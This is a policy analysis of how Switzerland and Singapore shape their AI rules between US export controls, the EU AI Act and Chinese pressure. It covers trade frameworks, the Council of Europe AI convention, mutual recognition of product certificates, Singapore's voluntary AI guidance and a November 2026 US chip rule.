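Switzerland's talks with the United States began from a similar position. American tariffs on Swiss goods reached 39 percent in August 2025. In November the two governments announced a framework that would lower them to 15 percent, along with plans for large Swiss investments in the United States. Under the framework, the two countries would also cooperate on export controls and investment screening, and Switzerland would commit not to introduce a digital services tax. The framework was a statement of intent to negotiate a treaty and,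 unlike the Malaysian text, contained no obligation to match future American controls.

The EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement, signed in May 2025, places the same limits on both sides. Neither may force companies to store data locally without a legitimate reason, charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, or require companies to hand over software source code as a condition of market access. Regulators can still demand source code for an investigation. Singapore did not have to copy the EU's AI Act, and it did not receive an adequacy decision for personal data.

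| Text | Legal force | What it asks on AI rules | What it asks on security controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Non-binding | Nothing | Cooperation in enforcing each country's own policies |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | Non-binding; worded as aims | Support for "pro-innovation" frameworks | Nothing specific |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Political declaration | A working group on policy frameworks | Stronger enforcement of national policies |
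| US–Malaysia agreement, October 2025 | Binding once in force | Nothing on AI products; limits on digital taxes and agreements | Alignment with US export controls; no backfilling |
| US–Switzerland framework, November 2025 | Non-binding basis for a treaty | No digital services tax | Cooperation, without automatic matching |
| EU–Singapore agreement, May 2025 | Binding once in force | Free data flows; protection of source code | Nothing |

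The American texts contain few requirements on how a small state regulates AI products and many on who receives sensitive technology. A government that wants light AI rules therefore gives up almost nothing in domestic policy by signing them, but signing hurts its trade with China.

### What China offers and what it threatens

China's proposals for global AI governance suit governments that don't want to choose a side. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. It also calls on suppliers to obey the laws of the countries where they operate. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. The plan promises help with infrastructure and training, especially for developing countries.

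These documents contain no request that small states adopt Chinese AI law. The offer of help is worth less to rich states like Singapore and Switzerland than to a poor country, but the objection to closed groups addresses their real fear of losing access to one of the two markets.

Chinese institutions also court companies directly. Swissinfo's *China is courting Swiss start-ups for their intellectual property* (2026) describes offers of interest-free funding, years of free office space and business-friendly regulation. As the headline suggests, the start-ups may give up their technology in return. A Swiss company that accepted could later have trouble buying American chips if a Chinese investor became its ultimate parent.

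China's pressure on governments has been more direct than its proposals. In April 2025 its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against countries that made deals with the United States at China's expense. In November it expressed grave concern about the US–Malaysia agreement. China can act on such warnings because it supplies about 90 percent of the world's processed rare earths, which Ang notes are needed for semiconductors and magnets.

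Singapore has to weigh this against its close military ties with the United States. Simanjuntak cites a 2026 survey by the ISEAS research institute in which 66.3 percent of Singaporean respondents said they would choose China over the United States if forced to pick, up from 47.1 percent a year earlier. She reads Singapore's signature on the Pax Silica Declaration as an easy way to avoid overcommitting to China. The declaration's non-binding wording supports her reading, because it gave Beijing little to object to on legal grounds.

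### Does membership bring better treatment?

Academics in Singapore expected the country to benefit from joining. Atreyi Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore told Ang that membership could bring a say in joint ventures, protection against supply shocks and access to the latest AI technology.

Events in 2026 tested the last of these. In June, the same month that Pax Silica's members met in Washington, the US Commerce Department made the AI developer Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Simanjuntak writes that there was no warning. The cutoff applied to nationals of Pax Silica's other member countries, including founding members. The department later reversed the decision, but India asked for assurances that it would not happen again.

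The second event was the November 2026 chip rule. BIS dated its announcement 15 November, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration and so agreed to help protect sensitive technology. The United States described Singapore that day as a place from which such technology might leak.

The rest of the list does not suggest that Pax Silica membership or a trade deal made much difference either. BIS named Malaysia and Indonesia, though both had signed trade agreements. It did not name the Philippines, a Pax Silica member, but it also did not name Switzerland, which has better access to chips than Singapore and has apparently signed nothing. Singapore's role as a distribution hub explains its place on the list better than its diplomacy does.

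The UAE may not be a true counterexample. It joined Pax Silica in early 2026, a few months before BIS relaxed its licence requirement in July, but the country had already had a bilateral framework with the United States since May 2025 and had also promised very large investments. Israel already had favourable treatment in the country groups before Pax Silica existed.

Singapore may have fared worse outside the group. Nobody can observe that directly, but the coming months will offer a partial test. BIS is still taking comments on the chip rule, and one of the new working groups will deal with "safe harbours and supply chain security hubs", which describes Singapore well. If BIS later exempts Singapore but keeps the requirement for Malaysia, membership will look more valuable.

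Other benefits have been modest so far. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* finds few tangible outcomes, including a training scheme with Stanford University. The Philippines got a 4,000-acre industrial zone. Helberg has also announced Pax Pass, which would speed members' AI-related cargo through Panama.

Simanjuntak suggests that Southeast Asian states could get more by negotiating together. For example, they might win a guarantee of advance notice before Washington restricts access to advanced models, which would have been useful in June. She doubts they will negotiate together, because the countries with the most valuable minerals have the strongest reason to make their own deals.

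### Do American and EU demands conflict?

The American and EU demands described so far mostly do not conflict in law, meaning that a company or government can usually obey both. For example, a Singaporean company can document its hiring software for EU regulators and also apply to BIS for a licence for the chips that software runs on.

The Commission signed Pax Silica's founding declaration on the EU's behalf in June 2026. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) links the signature to the EU's own plans for chips and technological sovereignty, a phrase close to the one Helberg had denounced. The EU evidently sees no contradiction between those plans and joining Pax Silica. The announcement covers only the founding declaration.

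It is less certain whether the EU also signed the June statement, which includes the clause on regulation. Middle East AI News reports that all members did, but it also confuses the 35 signatories with the group's membership. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, counts 35 "countries and regions", which could include the EU but does not name it. Either way, the statement would not legally require the EU to repeal or weaken any part of the AI Act.

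Narrower promises could create a real conflict. If a small state copied the AI Act's power to inspect the source code of high-risk systems, but had also promised the United States never to demand source code from American companies, using that power on those companies would break the promise. The state could avoid this if the promise had an exception for regulators, like the one in the EU–Singapore agreement. A duty to consult the United States about new digital agreements could also delay a deal with the EU, but would not forbid one.

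Companies that do business with both the United States and China can already face conflicting legal demands over AI. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could breach American export controls, even outside the United States. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measure might violate China's law against foreign sanctions. A Singaporean bank with a branch in Shanghai could therefore face one legal risk if it used the chips and another if it refused them on American instructions. It might avoid both by choosing a different chip, provided it could show that it did so for its own commercial reasons.

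## Why did Switzerland decide against its own AI act?

The EU is Switzerland's largest export market, which gives the country a strong reason to copy the AI Act. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, decided instead to ratify a human rights treaty on AI, amend the laws of individual sectors where the treaty requires it, and add voluntary measures. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025) adds that work would continue on AI rules for sectors such as healthcare and transport.

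### The options before the Federal Council

In November 2023 the Federal Council asked officials for approaches compatible with both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) and the foreign ministry led the work. BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) sets out three approaches, one of them in two versions, and each goes further than the one before.

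| Option | What it would add | Effect on private companies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue sector by sector | New rules only where an office sees a need | Varies by sector | Gaps and contradictions on common problems such as transparency |
| Ratify the convention, minimal version | For example, a public register of the state's AI systems; impact assessments | Only a limited group would have to assess risks | Narrower protection of rights |
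| Ratify the convention, fuller version | Supervisors might get powers to issue decisions and penalties | Duties similar to the state's, perhaps including registration | More burdens on business |
| Ratify the convention and pass an act modelled on the EU's | Risk categories that match the EU's; duties for providers and deployers | EU-style duties, even for products sold only in Switzerland | Dense regulation; new barriers to imports from outside the EU |

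The Federal Council said its choice was meant to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights (including economic freedom), and increase public trust in AI. In its report, BAKOM judged that continuing as before would cost least but would meet these aims only with difficulty. Most of the 41 federal offices that answered its survey also said that a purely sectoral approach was not enough.

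An EU-style act would have closed the gaps but cost more. Swiss companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU will have to pay for compliance anyway, so the extra cost would fall mainly on companies that sell only in Switzerland. BAKOM could not estimate how many of these there would be. The Swiss government's separate legal analysis found that moving towards the AI Act would require extensive legislation.

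BAKOM also pointed out that a Swiss copy of the Act would not by itself make it easier to sell in the EU. The EU would still have to agree to accept Swiss certificates for AI.

Businesses mostly opposed copying the EU's AI Act in full. Companies told BAKOM that they feared paperwork and preferred small changes to existing laws, and many wanted to wait and see how EU members applied the Act. They also asked the government to avoid a "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss rules that differ from the EU's or go beyond them. The law firm Homburger describes avoiding one as an aim of Swiss policy. The main business federation, economiesuisse, rejected an EU-style act and welcomed the February decision in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*.

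The evidence on what Swiss companies need is thin. Very few answered BAKOM's questionnaire about the AI Act, and BAKOM had no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market. It also found that businesses did not share a single position. The advice to wait looks good in hindsight, though, because the EU later postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

### What the convention requires

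The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the first day, and Switzerland signed in March 2025. A state that has signed is not bound by the convention until it ratifies it.

A state that ratifies the convention must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must apply principles including transparency, accountability, equality and reliability. It must also provide legal remedies for people whose rights an AI system affects, and create a framework for assessing risks and a body to supervise compliance. The convention does not cover defence or most research, and each state may decide whether to apply it to national security.

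The convention applies directly to public authorities. For private companies, a state only has to address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose and declare what measures it will use. This gives governments a lot of discretion, but BAKOM concluded that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough in Switzerland.

In the private sector, BAKOM would apply the convention only where fundamental rights already affect relations between private parties. The standard Swiss example is the constitutional right to equal pay for women and men, which an employee can invoke against a private employer. Swiss law otherwise offers patchy protection against discrimination by private parties. If a recruiter's software ranks applicants with foreign surnames lower, the convention's effect on their situation depends largely on how the Swiss parliament implements it.

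| | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | States, which then make rules for others | Providers and deployers directly, public and private |
| Main purpose | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Safe products in a single market; protects rights mostly indirectly |
| Risk | Measures in proportion to the risk, which each state designs | Fixed categories with detailed duties |
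| Banned uses | None; states must consider whether they need bans | A list of banned practices |
| Private companies | Each state chooses suitable measures | Same rules in every member state |
| Penalties | Each state designs its own supervision | Fines as a share of worldwide turnover |

Swiss law already meets some of these requirements, such as public consultation on important questions about AI. The largest gaps concern supervision and risk assessment. The Federal Office of Justice's briefing papers, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), explain why the impact assessment in the data protection act falls short. Companies must carry one out only when their processing of personal data creates a high risk, so an AI system that uses no personal data does not require one. The assessment also does not directly cover discrimination, especially by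 private companies.

Enforcement is also weak. If a high risk remains after the assessment, a company normally has to consult the data protection commissioner, but it can consult its own data protection adviser instead, so the commissioner sees very few private-sector cases. Companies are not fined simply for skipping the assessment, although the commissioner can order them to carry one out and threaten a fine.

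The justice office also considers whether Switzerland should ban some uses of AI, such as emotion recognition and social scoring. It thinks a statutory ban would be largely symbolic for public authorities, because the constitution already forbids them to restrict fundamental rights without a legal basis, and parliament could repeal a ban at any time. These constitutional limits do not apply to private companies, so banning such uses by companies would need an explicit law. The Federal Council declined to copy the whole Act but did not rule out copying parts of it.

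### A draft in spring 2027

The Federal Council originally wanted a draft law ready for consultation by the end of 2026, along with a plan for the voluntary measures. BAKOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 28 October, puts the consultation in spring 2027. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* still gives the earlier date.

The draft will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. After the consultation, the government must send a bill to parliament, and opponents can then demand a popular vote on ratification. The revision of the data protection act took six years from bill to entry into force. If the AI bill takes about as long, the Swiss rules would start well after the EU's duties for hiring software and other listed high-risk uses, which begin in December 2027.

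The voluntary measures have moved faster. In October 2026 BAKOM presented an overview of what federal offices are doing about AI in their sectors. It also presented a guide to help companies and associations write their own codes of conduct, with ready-made text at three levels of detail. The Swiss government's digital advisory board has also discussed self-regulation proposals from the media and energy industries. Such codes may well improve the practice of companies that adopt them, but the people affected, such as rejected job applicants, generally cannot enforce them.

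Civil society groups had asked for more. In 2024 a coalition around AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, urged the Federal Council to act because AI can discriminate. The promised rules on non-discrimination could meet that demand. But a minimal version of the convention would give many private employers and insurers few new duties, and the February decision seems closer to the minimal version than to the fuller one, since it limits general rules to central areas that affect fundamental rights and favours sector laws wherever possible.

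### Copying EU rules to protect exports

Switzerland has long copied EU rules without being required to. Swiss politicians call this *autonomer Nachvollzug*, roughly "autonomous adoption". It became more important after voters rejected membership of the European Economic Area in 1992. Parliament can decide each time whether to follow the EU, but exporters usually want it to, because they can then design a product to one set of requirements.

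Switzerland's federal act on technical barriers to trade requires officials to write technical rules that don't obstruct trade, which means aligning them with those of the country's most important trading partners. BAKOM notes that under a sectoral approach, each office would be responsible for this alignment where its industry needs access to the EU market. So even without a Swiss AI act, an office that regulates lifts or medical devices has a legal reason to consider the EU AI Act's requirements for them.

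Even if Switzerland copies an EU rule, Swiss manufacturers still have to prove to someone the EU trusts that their products comply. The mutual recognition agreement between Switzerland and the EU is meant to let them do this.

### One test or two

The agreement covers 20 product sectors and about two thirds of the value of industrial goods traded between Switzerland and the EU. Where it applies, both sides recognise each other's technical rules as equivalent. A Swiss testing body can certify a product under Swiss rules, and the manufacturer can then sell it in the EU without a second certificate. The manufacturer also doesn't need a representative in the EU, even in sectors where the EU would otherwise require one.

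Switzerland lost mutual recognition for medical devices in May 2021, when stricter EU rules adopted in 2017 took effect. Switzerland had passed equivalent legislation, but the EU refused to update the mutual recognition agreement because negotiations on the institutional side of their relationship had made too little progress. Switzerland broke off those negotiations the same month. To sell in the EU, Swiss manufacturers now have to get their devices certified by a body there and appoint a representative in the EU.

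Switzerland rewrote its privacy law, and in 2024 the European Commission confirmed that the country protects personal data adequately. But equivalent law was not enough for medical devices, because the EU tied recognition to a wider political dispute. That experience would be a good reason to doubt that copying the AI Act would ease access to the EU market. BAKOM's report describes the medical-device case but does not present it as a reason for the February decision.

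AI now creates a similar problem in other sectors, because the agreement does not cover the AI Act's requirements. In early 2025, before the EU amended the Act, BAKOM counted 12 of the 20 sectors as affected by it when their products contain AI. The 12 include machinery, lifts, toys, vehicles and medical devices. In these sectors, AI counts as high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to test the product.

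An imaginary company in Lucerne makes lifts with an AI system that detects dangerous faults. At present, a Swiss body can certify the lift for both the Swiss and EU markets. Once the EU's duties for AI in regulated products apply, the company will also need a body in the EU to assess the AI system, even if the lift itself has not changed. It will have to appoint an EU representative for the AI requirements and put an importer's address on the packaging. A competitor in Munich also has to satisfy the AI Act, but it can use one EU testing body for everything.

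BAKOM expected these extra steps to begin in August 2027, as did the legal summary on Mondaq, but the EU's amendment has since moved the date to August 2028. To avoid the double assessment, Switzerland would have to align its product rules in the affected sectors with the AI Act and persuade the EU to extend the agreement to AI. BAKOM said the extension would be possible only after a new package of Swiss–EU treaties takes effect, in 2028 at the earliest.

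The package is meant to stabilise and develop the whole relationship with the EU, so its approval depends on much more than AI. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Swiss–EU package* (2025), the government expected to submit it to parliament in March 2026. Parliament has to approve it, and voters may have the final say. Under the EU's original timetable, Swiss manufacturers would have faced at least several months of double assessment in any case. The postponement makes it just possible to extend the agreement in time, but a delay or a defeat at the polls would rule that out.

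BAKOM warned in 2025 that the EU might also refuse to update the agreement for machinery, construction products and toys, whose EU rules were being revised too. A Swiss machine builder could then need a second certificate for the whole machine, whether or not it contained AI.

### The Swiss chair and Geneva's conferences

Switzerland helped write the convention it now plans to adopt. Thomas Schneider, deputy director of BAKOM, chaired the drafting committee, in which 57 countries from almost every region took part. In The Swiss Times' *Council of Europe committee draws up AI agreement with “global reach”*, Schneider says that the will to conclude an agreement with global reach prevailed in the end. CADE's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* describes the country as instrumental in drafting the convention.

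It is harder to tell how much of the text reflects Swiss preferences. The text leaves governments free to decide how to treat private companies, which suits Switzerland well. But the talks included all the G7 countries, several of which had no general AI law, and the EU wanted a text compatible with the AI Act, so almost any chair would have needed flexible wording to get agreement. A chair can still influence which compromises the delegates discuss and when. A state that chaired the talks would also have found it awkward not to ratify. BAKOM made a similar argument for ratification, saying it would be consistent with Switzerland's pursuit of common international rules in the negotiations.

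Geneva gives Switzerland a second source of influence. The city hosted the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. Geneva will also host the next world AI summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a paper by the Swiss ministries UVEK and EDA on hosting the event, notes that the summits began at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023 with a focus on safety.

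Other governments do come to Geneva to discuss AI, so this is more than an announced niche. Switzerland gives them a venue and a chair rather than a service such as testing AI systems. The Swiss government also has modest ambitions for the rules that might result. Albert Rösti, the communications minister, welcomed international governance in July 2026 if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). In November the Federal Council opposed a parliamentary motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it shared part of the aim (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). A host that asks for little may find it easier to keep the United States, China and the EU in the talks, but it is also less likely to get binding commitments from them.

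### Distance from the EU, or convergence by other means?

Switzerland has not adopted the AI Act as a general law. It has no list of high-risk uses and no AI fines based on turnover, and companies that serve only Swiss customers usually fall outside the Act. The difference between Swiss and EU law matters most for services such as hiring and credit assessment, where the mutual recognition agreement is of little help.

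Swiss companies that export AI products to the EU must follow the EU's AI Act whatever the Federal Council decides. Lara Burkhalter, a legal researcher at Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), advises Swiss organisations to take the Act's reach into account even though Switzerland has its own approach. Since the EU is the main foreign market for Swiss AI products, the companies with the most at stake will often have to meet EU rules first. Whether they then sell the same version in Switzerland depends on how much a second version would cost.

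Switzerland is also converging with EU rules in some sectors, though selectively. Its draft law on large online platforms and search engines shares the aims of the EU's Digital Services Act and would likewise require transparency about advertising and recommendation systems and give researchers access to data. But according to a summary on Mondaq, the draft covers only very large services and leaves out the hosting and caching companies that the EU law includes. Switzerland seems to be copying the parts aimed at the largest companies, most of which are foreign.

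Not every sector law follows the EU. When the government consulted on a copyright bill for news media in 2023, most respondents opposed covering AI in it. In June 2026 parliament sent the bill back so that it would address AI, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament considers adding AI apps to media copyright bill* (2026). This change is more likely due to domestic pressure from publishers than to the AI Act.

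Trade relations with the United States also make copying the EU's AI Act in full less attractive. In BAKOM's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government promised that its plan for voluntary measures would take account of compatibility with its "main trading partners", in the plural. An EU-style act could have created new obstacles for American AI products while Switzerland was seeking lower tariffs from Washington.

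On the evidence so far, Switzerland is aligning its AI rules with the EU's where exports depend on it and keeping its freedom to set its own elsewhere. Switzerland followed this pattern long before AI regulation. The product sectors will be the clearest test. If Switzerland writes the AI Act's requirements into its rules for lifts and medical devices before August 2028, it will have adopted part of the Act without passing an AI act of its own. If the treaty package fails, it may have to decide whether to adopt those requirements even though its manufacturers would still need a second certificate.

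## How does Singapore keep its AI rules voluntary and compatible with others?

Singapore, like Switzerland, has no general AI act. It has less reason than Switzerland to write the EU's requirements into its product rules, because it sells much less to the EU. Its government publishes voluntary guidance, provides free software for testing AI systems, and explains how the test results fit larger powers' frameworks. A company that follows the guidance can reuse some of the work in other markets. But this helps little with the November 2026 chip rule, because that rule treats buyers differently depending on where they are headquartered.

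### Guidance from 2019 to 2026

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and promotes digital industries, produces most of Singapore's general AI guidance. Mayer Brown's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* (2026) lists a Model AI Governance Framework from January 2019, revised a year later, and a separate framework for generative AI from May 2024. In January 2026 IMDA added a framework for AI agents, which can plan several steps and act for their users, for example by updating a database or making a payment.

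The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) divides the advice into four parts. An imaginary online shop with an agent that answers complaints and pays refunds could apply them as follows:

1. Before launch, the shop limits what the agent can reach. It might see a customer's orders but not the whole customer database.
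2. A named employee remains responsible, and staff approve refunds above an amount the shop chooses. Regular audits guard against "automation bias", the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well so far.
3. Engineers test the agent, let it connect only to approved services, introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it.
4. Customers learn that they are dealing with an agent and can ask for a person. Employees whose routine work the agent takes over get enough training to keep their basic skills.

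The ministry calls this the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy AI agents. IMDA intends to keep revising it and updated it in May 2026.

Singapore has separate AI guidance for finance. In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT. In November 2025 it proposed more detailed guidelines on how financial firms should manage AI risks.

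To encourage companies to adopt AI, the government will also offer tax deductions for 2027 and 2028 of 400 percent on qualifying AI spending, capped at S$50,000 a year, according to Mayer Brown.

### Which rules are binding

| Instrument | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| Model frameworks for AI, generative AI and agents | No one |
| AI Verify, a testing toolkit | No one |
| FEAT principles for finance | No one by law, though MAS supervises the firms they address |
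| Personal Data Protection Act, 2012 | Private organisations that handle personal data |
| Election advertising amendment, 2024 | Anyone who publishes online election advertising |
| Online safety act, 2025 | People who post certain harmful content, and the platforms that carry it |

Singapore has no general law governing the use of AI (Mayer Brown), but parliament has passed narrow rules on AI-generated content. A 2024 amendment bans realistic fake images, audio and video during elections if they show candidates saying or doing things that never happened. A 2025 act gives victims of online abuse, including abusive deepfakes, a way to have the material removed.

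The data protection act matters more for most AI companies. The act is binding, so an employer in Singapore that uses hiring software has to follow it when handling applicants' data. In March 2024, the privacy regulator issued advisory guidelines on how the act applies to AI systems that make recommendations or decisions.

A bank is also less free than the online shop to ignore voluntary rules. Ignoring the FEAT principles breaks no law, but the bank has to explain itself to the authority that licenses and inspects it.

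### A fairness test under four frameworks

IMDA introduced AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022 and later made it open source. It combines technical tests with questions about how a company manages its system. Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Another crosswalk covers ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI.

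The fairness requirement shows how much of the work a company can reuse. Suppose a Singaporean company tests its hiring software on 400 past applicants whom recruiters had judged suitable, half of them men and half women (the figures are invented). The software rejects 20 of the men and 36 of the women:

20 ÷ 200 = 10% of suitable men rejected

36 ÷ 200 = 18% of suitable women rejected

The gap is 8 percentage points. AI Verify sets no pass mark, so the company has to decide whether the gap is acceptable and record why it chose this measure of fairness over others.

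NIST's framework has a close counterpart, Measure 2.11, under which an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. The test report covers most of this. NIST would also expect the company to have identified who might be harmed and to act on what it finds, so a report that only recorded the gap would be incomplete.

An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 would be less interested in the 8 points, because the standard concerns the management system around the software, including who is responsible for impact assessments, how the company controls the quality of its data and what happens after a bad result. The report is evidence that the company ran one test. To be certified, the company would have to show that it tests regularly, audits itself and corrects problems.

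| | What the test report contributes | What the company still needs |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Measured and documented bias | A description of the people affected; a response to the gap |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An example of the testing process at work | A complete management system; an outside audit if it wants a certificate |
| EU AI Act, for hiring software | Material for the technical documentation | Checks on training data, risk and quality management, logs, human oversight, a declaration of conformity, CE marking, registration and an EU representative |

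The EU's requirements differ in kind as well as number. To sell its hiring software in Germany, the company must declare under its own legal responsibility that the product meets the AI Act. It can do the assessment itself, and the bias figures will help. But the Act presumes compliance only where a company follows harmonised European standards, and neither an AI Verify report nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates that presumption. The crosswalks save engineers some repeated work, but they don't give the company a legal right to sell.

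Little public data exists on who uses AI Verify, so it is hard to know how many companies benefit. IMDA reported in 2023 that the pilot had attracted interest from more than 50 companies, including large multinationals. Those companies may not all have used the toolkit, and because it is open source, anyone can download it without telling IMDA whether they ran a test. Without figures on completed tests, or on customers and regulators who relied on them, AI Verify is weak evidence that Singapore has found a niche in testing.

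### Work with ASEAN and other small states

Under its national AI strategy, Singapore aims to be an "ambitious and pragmatic international partner" on AI innovation and governance. As part of this effort, it hosted a conference on AI safety research in 2025. The conference produced the Singapore Consensus, which divides technical research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. The Consensus compares AI with aviation, where manufacturers compete for customers but share safety information.

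Yang accepts that purely technical research is valuable but doubts that it can stay separate from politics for long, because people's ideas of "safety" and "risk" depend on their culture and political system. For example, researchers in Beijing and San Francisco may agree on how to measure whether a model resists manipulation but still disagree about which answers it should refuse to give.

Singapore has more direct influence in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members adopted a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024. The guide has the same four main parts as Singapore's 2020 framework: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations, and communication with the people affected. Singapore also leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance, as the digital ministry noted in January.

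In 2024, IMDA published an *AI Playbook for Small States*, which Singapore prepared with Rwanda through a forum of small countries at the United Nations. It collects the experience of the forum's members with problems such as scarce data and a shortage of trained staff. A government with a handful of officials working on AI may find the playbook more useful than the AI Act.

### Does Singapore shape rules or translate them?

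The ASEAN guide is the best evidence that Singapore shapes rules, because it shares its structure, as well as general principles, with Singapore's framework. IMDA's framework for agents may be a second case, since IMDA could not have adapted a larger power's guide to agents if, as the ministry says, no comprehensive one existed. But the framework would show influence only if other governments borrowed from it. The ministry's press release quotes the testing company Resaro praising the framework for filling a critical gap, but Resaro sells AI testing and benefits when governments recommend such testing.

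The crosswalks support the objection that Singapore mostly translates, because they match AI Verify's requirements to texts that other bodies wrote. If NIST revises its framework, Singapore will have to update the crosswalk, but NIST does not need to change anything when IMDA revises AI Verify. Mayer Brown describes the toolkit as testing systems against "internationally recognised principles", and such a toolkit is useful because it adds few requirements of its own.

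Both descriptions seem right, for different audiences. Singapore shapes guidance for neighbours with fewer resources, as long as following it is voluntary. There is much less evidence that it has changed US or EU rules. Translating between them can still be worth the effort for a country whose companies sell to both markets, but this depends on the larger powers continuing to publish requirements that companies anywhere can meet.

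### The search for "trusted access"

Under the chip rule of November 2026, a Singaporean data centre could follow every IMDA framework and still need an American licence for new chips.

Singapore's digital and trade ministries responded within hours. In a joint statement reported in AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), they said they were studying the rule, consulting affected companies and talking to American officials about its scope and about how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". The statement, as reported, did not criticise the rule. They added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to get round other countries' laws, including export controls.

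By the time Josephine Teo, the digital minister, appeared at an event on the day of the announcement, she had already spoken with the US deputy secretary of state (Stan, 2026, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*). On 17 November she met Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department under secretary in charge of export controls. They agreed to follow up on "practical arrangements" for continued access (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

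Officials have not publicly explained what a company would have to do to count as trusted. The arrangements could mean faster licences, a list of approved companies like the one for the UAE, or an exemption for the whole country. These options would affect a small Singaporean operator very differently, since it might never get onto a list of approved companies.

On 1 December Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica at the State Department, praised Singapore's cooperation and said, "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" (AsiaOne, *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres*, 2026). Singapore has long wanted this role. Helberg also repeated that trustworthy entities would keep their access to American technology. His offer is limited, though, because the Commerce Department rather than the State Department grants the licences and would presumably decide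 whether a Singaporean standard was good enough.

The timing of the rule also suggests that Singapore's reputation for good governance had limited influence. Stan, citing the news site Semafor, writes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put off adding Singapore to the list several times and acted once his own department was criticized. Singapore may have benefited from those delays, but political pressure in Washington grew in November after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed.

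### Two companies in the same building

Ramkishen Rajan, an economist at the National University of Singapore, points out that two companies in the same building could face different rules depending on where they are headquartered (Young (2026), in *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*). Amazon, Microsoft and Google can use the exemption for American companies, but Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, cannot.

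Singtel rents out Nvidia chips through a service called RE:AI, which it describes as "a sovereign AI platform that serves Singapore only". Its customers are mostly public agencies and research bodies. The platform has a planned capacity of 6 megawatts, of which 4 are already installed. Singtel plans to start adding the other 2 in the quarter that begins in January 2027. It will need a US licence for any chips that have not yet arrived, so up to a third of the planned capacity depends on American approval.

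Singtel expects the impact to be "minimal" and says it will work with the government to get the licences. It may well be right, because BIS can easily check its local customers and its largest shareholder is Temasek, the state investment company. A smaller competitor without those advantages has less reason to expect the same.

American companies had an advantage under the AI Diffusion Rule too. In February 2025, Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry told parliament that it would make sure American cloud companies could keep operating under the rule's worldwide approval scheme, and would help local companies apply for a separate national one. It wanted both local and international companies in Singapore to have enough computing power, according to its *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025). An AI start-up that only wants to rent chips may not care who owns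 them, but unequal treatment is a problem for Singapore's own cloud industry even when chips are plentiful.

American ownership has not removed all uncertainty. The day after the announcement, Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data centre company Digital Realty, stressed that the rule was still interim (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). On 27 November, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said the government had been unable to confirm whether Nvidia had stopped shipping servers to Singapore.

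### What Singapore's export law covers

Singapore has its own export controls under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, in force since 2003, which covers arms and "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses. According to Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview*, companies need a permit to export listed goods, to move them through Singapore on the way to another country, or to send controlled technology abroad electronically.

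Singapore's control list follows agreements among groups of countries, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use technology. Singapore bases the dual-use part on the EU's list, which Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions SGCO2025* describes as combining items from four multilateral regimes. The two lists are therefore similar largely because they share a source, rather than because of a Brussels effect.

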